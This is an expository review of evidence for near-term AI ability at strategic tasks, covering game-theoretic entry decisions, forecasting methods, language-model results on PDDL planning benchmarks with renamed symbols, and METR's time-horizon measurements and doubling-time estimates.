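# Near-term forecasts of AI capability in planning and strategic tasks, and their evidence

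## Strategic tasks and the ways of forecasting AI capability

Forecasts of AI capability predict what AI systems will be able to do by some date. Recent forecasts mostly concern large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models learn to predict and produce text by training on large amounts of it, and developers now usually train them further to reason and use tools. Language models have improved quickly at formal planning, long software tasks and predicting events. Some forecasters infer from this that the models will soon do strategic work too, such as running a company or managing a crisis between states.

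A strategic task is one that requires choosing and revising a course of action toward a broad goal when the future is uncertain, feedback is slow and others may react. It calls for foresight (judging uncertain outcomes accurately before they happen), planning (finding a sequence of actions that leads from the present situation to a goal) and response (changing the plan when events or other people's moves change the situation). These abilities do not always occur together, since an accurate forecaster may plan badly and a good planner may keep following a plan that events have made obsolete.

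### One decision that needs all three

*Dynamic Games with Symmetric Information*, a chapter of a game theory textbook (Rasmusen, 2005), uses a two-move game to model a firm deciding whether to enter a market that a single rival controls. If the firm enters, the incumbent either shares the market or starts a price war. The incumbent earns 300 alone, the two firms split 100 equally if they share the market, and a price war brings in nothing for either. Entry costs the firm 10, so it ends up with 40 if the incumbent shares, −10 if the incumbent fights and 0 if the firm stays out. The incumbent gets 50, 0 or 300, respectively.

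Foresight here means judging whether the price war will come. The incumbent has good reason to threaten one, but once the entrant is in, fighting earns the incumbent 0 and sharing the market earns it 50, so Rasmusen treats the threat as empty. Planning follows a rule that the textbook borrows, "look ahead and reason back", which means working out what the last player will do and choosing the earlier move accordingly. With these payoffs, the firm enters. Response comes after the textbook game ends. The incumbent might cut its prices anyway, perhaps to frighten off newcomers in its other markets, and the entrant would then have to hold out, withdraw or look for customers who care less about price.

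Real entrants don't know the payoffs or what the rival intends. If an entrant puts the probability of a price war at p, its expected profit is 40(1 − p) − 10p, or 40 − 50p, so entry is profitable only if p is below 0.8. A bad estimate of p can therefore reverse the decision to enter or stay out. The incumbent can also change the right decision if it finds a way to commit in advance to a price war, which makes its threat credible. An entrant that failed to notice this commitment would enter and lose money.

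### Why a long task need not be strategic

Research on AI agents tends to measure a task's difficulty by its length. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, defines a task's horizon as the number of sequential decisions or actions it takes, and its tasks have a checkable test of completion. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) also counts steps, but separates planning from execution. It argues that a model with a perfect plan can still make a mistake while carrying out a long series of steps. Even a system that gets each step right with probability 0.99 finishes a 100-step task only about 37% of the time if it never repairs a mistake.

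Strategic difficulty is different from the difficulty of completing many steps. Converting a large program from one programming language to another may take thousands of steps, but the goal stays fixed and automatic tests detect errors within minutes. The entry decision has only two moves, and both are strategic.

Part of the difference lies in the goal. An instruction such as "succeed in the new market" doesn't specify over what period or at what cost. *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (Simon, 1973) lists the conditions for a well-structured problem. There must be a definite test for any proposed solution. The solver must be able to represent the starting point, the goal and the states between them, know the possible moves, and predict accurately what each will do to the world. All this must take a practicable amount of computation. Designing an original house meets almost none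 of these conditions. There is no agreed test for the finished design, and the architect keeps finding new materials and layouts that no list made beforehand would have included.

Strategic work also involves hidden information. A manager sees sales and complaints but has to guess what customers would pay and what competitors are preparing. In *CEO-Bench*, Chen, Narasimhan and Liu (2026) simulate a company with this mix of visible and hidden information. They argue that the usual tests of agents are short, with a clear goal and quick feedback, whereas a manager works from noisy signals in conditions that keep changing.

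Slow feedback can prevent learning as well as delay it. Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, call an environment kind when feedback is accurate, plentiful and tied to the right action, and wicked when it is poor, misleading or missing. They retell the story of a New York physician who felt his patients' tongues for early signs of typhoid and was always right when he predicted the disease, because his own hands were spreading it. Businesses can face similar problems. A firm that stays out of a market never finds out what it would have earned by entering, and one that enters may not find out until years later, when the market it studied no longer exists.

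Strategic tasks also involve opponents who adapt. *What Makes a Decision Strategic?* (Leiblein, Reuer and Zenger, 2018) defines strategic decisions by their interdependence with other decisions made at the same time, with the decisions of other economic actors, and with decisions across time. It favors this definition over the common practice of calling a decision strategic because it seems important.

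Tasks can be strategic to different degrees. Chess has an adapting opponent and delayed feedback, but no hidden information or unclear goal. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) groups chess with protein folding, as a problem with a fixed objective and solutions that anyone can verify, and contrasts both with business strategy. Simon, by contrast, thought a single move was more or less well structured but a whole game was ill structured, because the opponent's replies keep changing the problem.

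### How researchers test AI systems

A language model on its own answers a prompt, but it can also be run as an AI agent, which takes many steps toward a goal using tools such as code and databases. The agent's harness is the software that supplies those tools, along with memory and instructions. An agent's score depends on both the model and the harness, and Chen, Wang and Qu list how much each contributes to the agent's ability as one of the field's open problems.

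A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. A score means little without a baseline, which is the score of a simple method or a group of people on the same tasks. Hurried volunteers make a baseline that is easier to beat than one from well-paid specialists. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) warns that human baselines often lack the rigour a fair comparison needs. Language models largely drafted this RAND report, and researchers checked it.

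Benchmarks also become less useful over time. A benchmark is saturated when scores cluster so close to the maximum that they no longer separate better models from worse ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) points out that a test far too hard for every model has the same problem. Contamination, the presence of test problems or answers in a model's training data, inflates the model's score. Researchers can check for it by deleting an option from a multiple-choice question and asking the model to supply it. A model should seldom manage this unless it has seen the question before. For predictions, a cleaner remedy is the prospective test, in which researchers record the predictions before anyone knows the outcome.

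A test may not measure the ability it is named after. Simon argued that the problems people face in the world are ill-structured, and become well structured only when someone prepares them for a solver. A benchmark's designers do this when they fix the goal and the available actions and decide which facts to supply, so a good part of a strategist's job is done before the model starts.

### The inference from tests to strategic work

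The argument that AI will soon do strategic work has four steps:

1. AI has improved on tests of planning and prediction.
2. Those tests measure abilities that strategic work needs.
3. The improvement will continue.
4. Nothing else that strategic work requires is missing.

The conclusion needs all four, and it is easy to mistake relevant evidence for complete evidence. Pilots need good eyesight, and an eye test measures it well, but a perfect score doesn't show that a person can land a plane.

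Different kinds of evidence inform different steps in a forecast. Formal planning problems, and contests in predicting world events or the fortunes of new ventures, show how far AI has improved. Looking closely at their tasks also helps show whether these tests have much to do with strategy. Measurements of long software tasks provide evidence about both the improvement so far and whether it will continue. Expert surveys and published timelines also address whether it will continue. Simulated companies and simulated nuclear crises require foresight, planning and response together, so they are better at exposing a missing ability. Evidence from real organisations helps show how relevant the tests are and what they leave out.

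### Three ways of forecasting capability

Trend extrapolation fits a curve to past measurements and extends it. A prominent example uses an AI agent's time horizon, which is the length of task the agent is predicted to complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a human expert. A quantity that doubles every d months grows by a factor F in d × log₂F months. A hundredfold rise takes about 6.6 doublings, which means about 40 months if d is six and 60 months if d is nine, so a three-month disagreement about the doubling time moves the forecast date by about 20 months.

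The method's main appeal is that it rests on observed data, but the curve doesn't show what causes the trend. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* notes that progress could slow if growth in computing power slows, or accelerate if AI systems begin to speed up AI research. The curve also forecasts only the quantity it plots, so forecasters still have to argue that this quantity represents the ability in question. That argument can weaken once developers start optimizing for the measure.

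Expert judgment includes surveys, standing panels that answer similar questions year after year, and prediction markets. It also includes superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments. People can weigh things that no data series records, such as a change in regulation or a promising idea that nobody has tried at scale, but their answers are easily swayed by how a question is worded. Sarma and colleagues also note that AI researchers have no special skill at forecasting, that superforecasters lack expertise in AI, and that no evidence shows how to weight the two groups' judgments. Neither group has a track record on unprecedented events.

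A third approach is to build a model from inputs such as computing power and research effort. Sarma and colleagues describe two influential examples. Ajeya Cotra's *Biological Anchors* (2020) projects when developers will have as much computing power as a reference point, typically an estimate of the human brain's capacity. Tom Davidson's 2023 model adds a feedback loop, in which AI that does part of the research speeds up the development of the next AI. The AI Futures Project's timeline forecasts also come from a model. Modelers have to state assumptions that survey respondents can leave unspoken. But modest changes to those assumptions can shift the forecast date by decades, and estimates of the brain's computing capacity differ by orders of magnitude. Nobody has systematically replicated or stress-tested Cotra's or Davidson's model.

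Sarma and colleagues treat agreement among the methods as stronger evidence than any one method gives alone. This seems only partly right, because experts read the trend charts and modellers use the trends as inputs. The RAND report also acknowledges that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, so they may make the same errors. Most of these forecasts predict when general intelligence or automated research will first exist, which may be well before organisations use it. A date for strategic ability must still be inferred from these forecasts.

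### Pattern recognition and planning

Critics often accept that language models recognise patterns but deny that they plan. A model gets its basic training by predicting the next word of existing text, so a natural guess is that it matches a new situation to similar old ones and produces what usually followed. A planner in the strict sense represents the situation, works out what each available action would change, and searches for a sequence that reaches the goal. The two are hard to tell apart on familiar problems, where the usual answer is also the right one, and easier to tell apart on unfamiliar problems, where it may be wrong. For example, a firm that relies on patterns stays out of a market because incumbents there have always fought newcomers, while a firm that reasons back from the payoffs may notice that the present incumbent is short of cash and cannot afford a price war.

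The AI researcher Yann LeCun argues that models of this type lack both a world model (an internal account of how the world works) and the capacity to plan. Csaszar and colleagues report a related objection from strategy research, which holds that foresight is not a pattern-recognition problem. An original strategy rests on a causal theory about something that has not happened yet, so the relevant data do not exist. Often nobody can say what the possible outcomes are, let alone how likely they are. Much of what good managers know is also tacit, learned in practice and never written down.

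The opposing argument starts from the premise that human foresight is poor. People consider only a few facts at a time, and the same person often gives different answers to the same question. A language model can draw on far more cases, combine many weak signals and judge more consistently. Csaszar and colleagues conclude that theory alone cannot decide between the two positions. This is a fair conclusion, since each position describes something real about strategic judgment.

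Simon would probably have distrusted the opposition between well-structured and ill-structured problems, because he saw no reason to think that ill-structured ones require a new kind of process. In his account, a familiar sort of problem solver can handle them if it has a very large memory and information about what its actions do. If he was right, an apparently missing ability may be a shortage of memory or feedback. But Simon was writing about programs that searched explicitly through possible moves, so his argument applies to language models only if they, or the harnesses around them, can also search. Researchers can check this with formal planning problems by changing a puzzle's wording, keeping its logic the same, and seeing whether the model still finds the plan.

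## Language models on formal planning problems

A formal planning problem has an initial state, a set of possible actions and a goal. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the action is possible, and effects, the changes it makes. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to one where the goal holds. Researchers write these problems in a standard notation, the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), and for decades they have built programs called classical planners to solve them. Most classical planners search through the states that different sequences of actions would produce. This search is planning in the strict sense, so classical planners make a good baseline for language models.

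### A worked example

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, illustrate planning with a truck that takes a package from Paris to London. Suppose that the truck starts in London and has to fetch the package first. Three kinds of action are enough:

| Action | Preconditions | Becomes true | Stops being true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive from X to Y | Truck in X; a route links X and Y | Truck in Y | Truck in X |
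| Load in X | Truck in X; package in X | Package on truck | Package in X |
| Unload in X | Truck in X; package on truck | Package in X | Package on truck |

The truck starts in London and the package in Paris. The goal is to have the package in London. One plan that works is to drive to Paris, load the package, drive back to London and unload it.

*ACPBench Hard* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard definition, in which a state s is the set of facts that are true at that moment. An action a is possible if s contains all its preconditions (pre(a) ⊆ s). Taking the action removes the facts it makes false, del(a), and adds the facts it makes true, add(a), so the new state is (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a). For example, driving the truck from London to Paris changes {truck in London, package in Paris} to {truck in Paris, package in Paris}.

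A validator is a program that does this calculation for every step of a proposed plan. It checks the first action's preconditions against the initial state, works out the new state, checks the second action against that, and so on. It then checks whether the final state meets the goal. It would reject a plan that began with loading, because the truck is still in London. Checking a plan is quick, but finding one can be slow because a problem with n facts has up to 2ⁿ states, so 30 facts allow more than a billion.

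Finding some valid plan is usually easier than finding the shortest one. The truck could drive to Paris, back to London and to Paris again before loading, and the resulting six-step plan would still be valid. To show that four steps is the minimum, a planner has to rule out every plan of three steps or fewer, which is easy here but soon becomes impractical in larger problems. Blocksworld is a classic problem in which the solver rearranges stacks of blocks by moving one block at a time. A solver can always succeed by putting every block on the table and then building the required stacks, but this wastes moves if some blocks were already in the right place. Researchers call the task satisficing planning when any valid plan will do, and optimal planning when only a shortest plan counts.

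### From PlanBench to o1

For several years language models did badly at these problems. Much of the evidence came from PlanBench, a benchmark that researchers at Arizona State University developed in 2022. They tested new models on the same 600 Blocksworld problems, which have three to five blocks and need plans of 2 to 16 steps. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) reported that by September 2024 the best ordinary language model, Llama 3.1 405B, solved 62.6% of them. When the researchers disguised the problems by changing the names but not the logic, no such model reached 5%. Even when they told GPT-4 what the disguised names stood for, it solved only 10%. They concluded that these models were retrieving something like a remembered answer and could not plan.

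OpenAI's o1-preview, released that month and trained to reason at length before answering, did much better than earlier models. It solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems, 52.8% of the disguised ones, and 37.3% when the researchers used random strings as names. A follow-up, *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), found a similar gap in Logistics, a package delivery problem, where o1-preview solved 94% of ordinary problems and 52% of disguised ones.

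o1-preview's success on small problems didn't carry over to larger ones. Its score fell to 23.6% on 110 Blocksworld problems that had 6 to 20 blocks and needed at least 20 steps. When Valmeekam and colleagues made 100 problems unsolvable, the model recognised 27 of them and wrote a full but useless plan for 54. Fast Downward, a classical planner, solved all 600 of the original problems on a personal computer in about a quarter of a second each. The model took 40 seconds per problem and cost about $42 per hundred problems.

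### Language models against classical planners

Corrêa and colleagues repeated the comparison with newer models and much harder problems. They generated 360 new problems, 45 in each of eight domains (types of problem) from the 2023 International Planning Competition. Because the problems were new, the models were less likely to have seen them in training. The largest Blocksworld problem had 477 blocks, and some problems needed more than 1,000 steps.

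Each language model received the problem in PDDL, two solved examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt and no tools, so it couldn't write a search program or run a planner. A validator checked its answer. Three classical planners, LAMA, DecStar and Scorpion Maidu, attempted the same problems with 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per problem. LAMA is a common baseline in this research, and the other two had each won a track of the 2023 competition.

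| Domain (45 problems each) | LAMA | DecStar | Scorpion Maidu | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld: restack blocks | 28 | 26 | 29 | 21 | 34 |
| Childsnack: make and serve sandwiches | 18 | 31 | 23 | 38 | 44 |
| Floortile: paint a floor pattern | 10 | 10 | 21 | 10 | 25 |
| Miconic: run an elevator | 45 | 45 | 45 | 35 | 36 |
| Rovers: coordinate planetary vehicles | 34 | 28 | 31 | 14 | 16 |
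| Sokoban: push boxes into place | 21 | 17 | 22 | 15 | 15 |
| Spanner: collect tools and tighten nuts | 15 | 38 | 30 | 45 | 45 |
| Transport: deliver packages | 33 | 32 | 33 | 27 | 30 |
| Total (360) | 204 | 227 | 234 | 205 | 245 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, solved more problems than any of the planners, and GPT-5 matched the planner LAMA. Some of the models' valid plans had more than 200 steps, and one of GPT-5's had 1,729. These results refute the claim that language models cannot plan, at least for problems of this kind.

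Whether language models plan better than classical planners depends on the mix of domains. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 36 more problems than Scorpion Maidu in Childsnack and Spanner but 25 fewer in the other six domains, for an overall lead of 11. Using the best of the three planners for each domain would have solved 253 problems.

Corrêa and colleagues note that language models do especially well where the same pattern of actions repeats. In Childsnack, a solver that has worked out how to make and serve one sandwich can reuse much of the routine for the next child. There is less scope for reuse in Sokoban, where the player can push boxes but not pull them, so one careless push can leave a box permanently stuck. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 15 Sokoban problems, while Scorpion Maidu solved 22. The gap was widest in Rovers, where several vehicles must divide the work of collecting samples, taking images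 and sending back data. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 16 of those problems and LAMA solved 34.

In OpenAI's GPT series, GPT-3.5 solved none of the 360 problems, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-5 solved 205. Most of that gain came in the four months between the tested versions of GPT-4.1 (April 2025) and GPT-5 (August 2025), so forecasters have no smooth trend to extend. Corrêa and colleagues think the jump probably happened because OpenAI trained GPT-5 specifically on problems that require reasoning. A forecast extrapolated from the earlier models would have missed the jump, and one that includes GPT-5 could overshoot if no comparable change in training follows.

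### Disguising the problems

The names in a planning problem can help a language model. For example, the action name "drive" suggests that the truck ends up somewhere else, regardless of the action's formal definition. Corrêa and colleagues therefore made a second version of every problem, replacing the names of all actions, relations and objects with random strings. The change does not affect classical planners because they do not use the meanings of names.

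Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 ordinary problems and 231 disguised ones, a drop of under 6%. Its predecessor, Gemini 3 Pro, fell from 233 to 203, GPT-5 from 205 to 152, and DeepSeek-R1 from 157 to 93. GPT-4.1 solved 20 ordinary problems and none of the disguised ones.

These results count against a simple version of the pattern-matching explanation, because a model that relied on familiar words would have failed almost completely, as the earlier models did. GPT-5 still solved a quarter fewer problems when the familiar words were replaced. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) reports a larger effect in Blocksworld, where a language model's success rate fell from 67.5% with no symbols renamed to 40% with all of them renamed.

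Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning shows that it often recognised the domain from its structure alone, despite the random strings. It consistently recognised Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport, but never the other four. The test therefore can't rule out that the model drew on similar problems in its training data for the domains it recognised.

If recognising the domains were the main reason for Gemini 3.1 Pro's success, it should have done much worse on the four it did not recognise, but the number of problems it solved there fell only from 141 to 134. It also had a net loss of seven problems across the four domains it did recognise, so recognition seems to have helped it little. However, a model's written reasoning may not reflect everything that produced its answer, so Gemini 3.1 Pro may have recognised a domain without mentioning it.

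Skilled human planners also recognise types of problem and apply known methods. In Blocksworld, Gemini 3.1 Pro often put all the blocks on the table and then built the required stacks, which is a sound method but suits one kind of problem. The renaming test shows that strong models can work from the logic of a problem without help from its vocabulary, but not that they search as a classical planner does or would cope with a problem unlike any they had seen.

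### Computing cost and missing guarantees

The language models used far more computing power than the planners. Each planner ran on a single processor core and typically solved a problem within seconds. DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of graphics-processor memory to run, and Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes reached its reasoning limit of 65,536 tokens (words or fragments of words) on disguised problems. The comparison therefore shows what each system did under its usual conditions, but not what the planners could have done with as much computing power as the models.

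Language models also give no guarantees. They may return an invalid plan or fail to find a plan when one exists. A validator rejects invalid plans, but it can't tell whether a valid plan is the shortest. Corrêa and colleagues counted any valid plan as a success. They say that classical planners still have a decisive advantage when the plan must be the shortest possible. This gap probably matters little for strategic work, since nobody can say what the shortest route to success in a new market would be.

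### Benchmarks with weaker results

Two other benchmarks seem to contradict these findings. *ACPBench Hard* breaks planning down into eight types of question, such as what an action will change or which step of a faulty plan fails first, with 1,040 questions from 13 domains. OpenAI's o1-preview, the strongest model overall, scored 89% at predicting the effects of an action, 44% at listing every action possible in a given state, and 12% at naming an action that could never become possible. Kokel and colleagues concluded that even the best models were far from planning reliably.

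Part of the disagreement comes from which models were tested. The newest were DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's open GPT OSS models. Kokel and colleagues limited most answers to 1,000 tokens and GPT OSS answers to 4,000. The marking was also strict, since a model that missed one of ten possible actions scored zero. Partial credit would have raised o1-preview's score from 44% to 57%. A model can fail this test and still find a valid plan, because a plan needs only one suitable action at each step.

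*SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) reduced Sokoban to a corridor with one box. The player starts at one end, the goal is at the other and the box is in between, so the only solution is to keep moving in the same direction. The corridors were 5 to 100 squares long. DeepSeek R1, GPT-5-mini and GPT-oss 120B did well on short corridors, but their accuracy declined once the solution took more than about 25 moves.

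The decline on long corridors looks more like a failure of counting than of planning, and Monti and colleagues largely accept that explanation. As in other long tasks, even a small chance of error at each step makes success unlikely over a long corridor. In an early version of their paper, they said the results suggested a fundamental constraint on forward planning. In the journal version, they instead attribute the decline to errors that build up when a model writes out its answer in a single pass. The later explanation fits better with the valid plans of more than 200 steps that Corrêa and colleagues found. The problems Corrêa and colleagues used also named every location, while the corridors were shown as rows of keyboard characters that a model had to count.

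Neither benchmark's published results cover the models of late 2026, but results on related puzzles suggest that scores would now be higher. According to *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek V4-Pro and GPT-5.4 failed every puzzle they attempted in April 2026. The puzzles came from three sets of 200, covering hard Sudokus, mazes and a Sudoku variant called Snowflake. In October, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol solved hard Snowflake puzzles almost every time, although the puzzles were different from those used in April. They did much worse on the hard Sudokus, and in many of their failures they returned no answer.

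The amount of reasoning a model does also greatly affects its performance. In *From Pixels to BFS* (2026), GPT-5.5 solved 96 of 100 mazes with a medium amount of reasoning and 15 with none. Tests that allow only short answers may therefore greatly underestimate a model's ability.

### Two planning abilities

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) raise a more serious challenge in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*. They argue that planning scores combine two abilities, only one of which improves with larger models and longer reasoning. They gave the questions from *ACPBench Hard* to 11 open models and analysed the answers with item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing. It estimates each test taker's ability and each question's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers.

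In the simplest version, a model with ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly with probability σ(θ − b), where σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Huang and colleagues found that two abilities explained the answers better:

P(correct) = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂)

Because the two terms multiply, strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in the other. If the first term is 95% and the second is 20%, the model gets the question right only 19% of the time.

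They call the first ability operational reasoning, which means judging whether an action is possible now and what it would change. The second, structural enumeration, means surveying all possible states to see what a solver can ever reach and what every plan must pass through. The table compares o1-preview's scores in the original benchmark with those of Qwen3.5-27B, one of the larger models that Huang and colleagues tested.

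| Question | Main ability | o1-preview | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| What will this action change? | Operational | 89% | 76% |
| Which actions are possible now? | Operational | 44% | 39% |
| Where does this plan first fail? | Operational | 26% | 93% |
| Which fact can never become true? | Structural | 66% | 57% |
| Which fact must every plan make true? | Structural | 56% | 54% |
| Which action can never become possible? | Structural | 12% | 7% |

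Qwen3.5-27B was allowed much more reasoning, so the two columns are not a fair comparison. A single score can also mislead because it doesn't show how close the wrong answers were. Most of o1-preview's errors on faulty plans were off by one step.

Comparisons of many models suggest that operational reasoning and structural enumeration are separate abilities. In a regression, the coefficient on the logarithm of model size was 4.34 for operational reasoning and 0.07 for structural enumeration. Step-by-step reasoning improved operational reasoning but slightly worsened structural enumeration.

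Huang and colleagues then tested their interpretation by enumerating the reachable states for the model. With the complete list, Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy on facts that can never become true rose from 57% to 70%. When the model instead had to write a program to produce the list, its accuracy fell to 35%. This was mostly because the program misdescribed the problem or listed the wrong states, and the model answered correctly whenever the program's list was correct.

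The split seems real for these models, but it is doubtful that structural enumeration stays flat in stronger ones. None of the models had more than 27 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that larger proprietary models might behave differently. Almost every model also scored near zero on questions about actions that can never become possible, so those questions could hardly reveal a difference between the models.

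*PetriBench* (2026), which tests reasoning about changing states, gives some reason to expect stronger models to do better. On its hard questions, GPT-5.6 Sol scored between 69% and 92% across three groups, while GPT-5.6 Luna, from the same generation, scored between 22% and 64%. The 69% is less impressive than it sounds, because weaker models scored almost exactly 50% on that group. *PetriBench*'s questions differ from those in *ACPBench Hard*, so nobody yet knows whether the newest models have closed the gap there.

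The two-ability account also fits the high scores that Corrêa and colleagues reported. A solver can often find a valid plan without checking every state, particularly when a routine works, but knowing that no plan exists requires something closer to a full check.

*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) included ten unsolvable problems among its 50. The models recognised that a problem was unsolvable in only 9% of attempts. The researchers deliberately chose models without special training in reasoning, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, so the result provides little evidence about current systems. But counting the valid plans a newer model finds doesn't show whether it can recognise an unsolvable problem either. This ability matters in strategy because a strategist who can't tell that a goal is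 out of reach may spend years and a lot of money pursuing it.

### What a formal problem leaves out

A formal planning problem meets nearly all of Simon's conditions for a well-structured problem. The problem statement specifies the goal, the available actions and exactly what each action does. PDDL can describe every state, and the validator provides a definite test of success.

The decision to enter a rival's market is hard to write as a formal planning problem. The action "enter" needs a fixed effect, but the incumbent decides whether entry leads to a shared market or a price war. The list of actions would also be incomplete. The firm might license its product or buy the incumbent, and someone has to think of those options before a planner can consider them.

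Translating a situation into a formal problem can itself introduce errors. In a second experiment, Monti and colleagues had GPT-5-mini describe each corridor in PDDL and pass the description to a classical planner, which improved the results only modestly. The planner usually solved the problem it was given correctly, but the model had often described a corridor of the wrong length. The programs that Qwen3.5-27B wrote often failed for a similar reason. Stronger models would probably describe a corridor correctly, but a market is much harder to describe, and no validator can detect that the description left out a competitor.

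Formal problems also rarely require the solver to respond to unexpected events. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues point out that in their tasks the solver can observe everything, each action has a certain result, and nothing changes unless the solver changes it. Even so, their best result fell from 78% when a model wrote a complete plan in advance to 40% when it acted one step at a time. Acting in steps didn't have to be harder, since an agent could have made the whole plan first and then carried it out. The agents checked the current state before only 7% of their actions, and most of their failures came from attempting an action that was impossible at that point. These were older models, but an agent that rarely checks its situation would do even worse in a company, where information is noisy and conditions can change without the agent doing anything wrong.

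The results are therefore strong evidence that AI has improved at planning, but much weaker evidence that the tests measure what strategic work requires. They show that a model can keep a long chain of actions consistent once someone has defined the problem. The tests include no uncertain events to foresee and no opponent who might upset the plan.

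## METR's time horizons for software tasks

Scores on planning problems have no natural unit. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 40 more of Corrêa and colleagues' problems than GPT-5 did, but nobody can say how much more useful work that represents. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, measures AI agents by the time a human expert needs for the same task, which is a more familiar unit. Its chart of time horizons has become the best-known evidence that AI capability is growing exponentially, and forecasters use it to predict when AI will automate AI research.

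### How METR measures a time horizon

METR introduced the time horizon measure in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. The suite it adopted in January 2026, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a few seconds. One of the longer ones, speeding up a Python program by running it on graphics processors, takes a specialist about eight hours. Every task has instructions and a program that marks the result pass or fail.

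The measurement has four steps:

1. Skilled professionals attempt each task against the clock, typically about four times in all. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which one very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary average.
2. An AI agent attempts each task, usually six to eight times.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time.
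4. The task length at which the curve crosses 50% is the agent's 50% time horizon, and the length at which it crosses 80% is its 80% horizon.

METR couldn't get usable human completion times for every task. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR relied on an expert's estimate for 29% of the tasks.

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the formula for the curve:

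P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here t is the human time for the task, and METR fits h and β separately for each agent. When t equals h, the expression inside σ is zero and the chance of success is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Solving the formula for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

Horizon at success rate p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

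For 80%, the term in brackets is 1/4. Taking h as 12 hours and β as 0.6, which roughly reproduces METR's results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the curve gives these predictions:

| Human time for the task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 82% |
| 4 hours | 66% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 48 hours | 30% |

The 80% horizon is about 1.2 hours, a tenth of the 50% horizon. An agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours therefore still fails about one in five tasks that take an expert a little over an hour.

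### What the hours mean

The hours in a 12-hour horizon are the time a human expert needs for a task. They indicate how difficult the task is, not how long an agent can work unattended. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write code in one go.

METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complex system in which each repair exposes another fault, so later steps depend on what the agent has already tried. METR would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, rather than as one thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them in parallel.

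The experts have about five years of relevant experience on average, but they have never seen the code before, so someone who worked on it every day would usually finish sooner. METR therefore compares a two-hour task to what a new employee or a freelancer could do in two hours.

A 50% success rate is an average across tasks, which can include some that a model always completes and others that it always fails. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes on METR's first suite. Among tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 AI models. A model's repeated attempts at a task all had the same result 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent, so rerunning a failed task often doesn't help.

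### The trend since 2019

Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, summarises how far the horizons have risen:

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

To estimate the rate of growth, METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. In January 2026, METR published new estimates that used the larger suite. The doubling time depends heavily on which models the line includes (confidence intervals in brackets, where METR gives them):

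| Models included | Doubling time, first suite | Doubling time, larger suite | Growth per year, larger suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| From 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) | 6.9 times |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

METR did not retest the oldest models, so the first row combines new estimates with old ones for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

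The estimated doubling time since 2023 became about a fifth shorter, mostly because METR changed the tasks. On the new suite, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the horizon of the later GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and it considers the new suite better overall.

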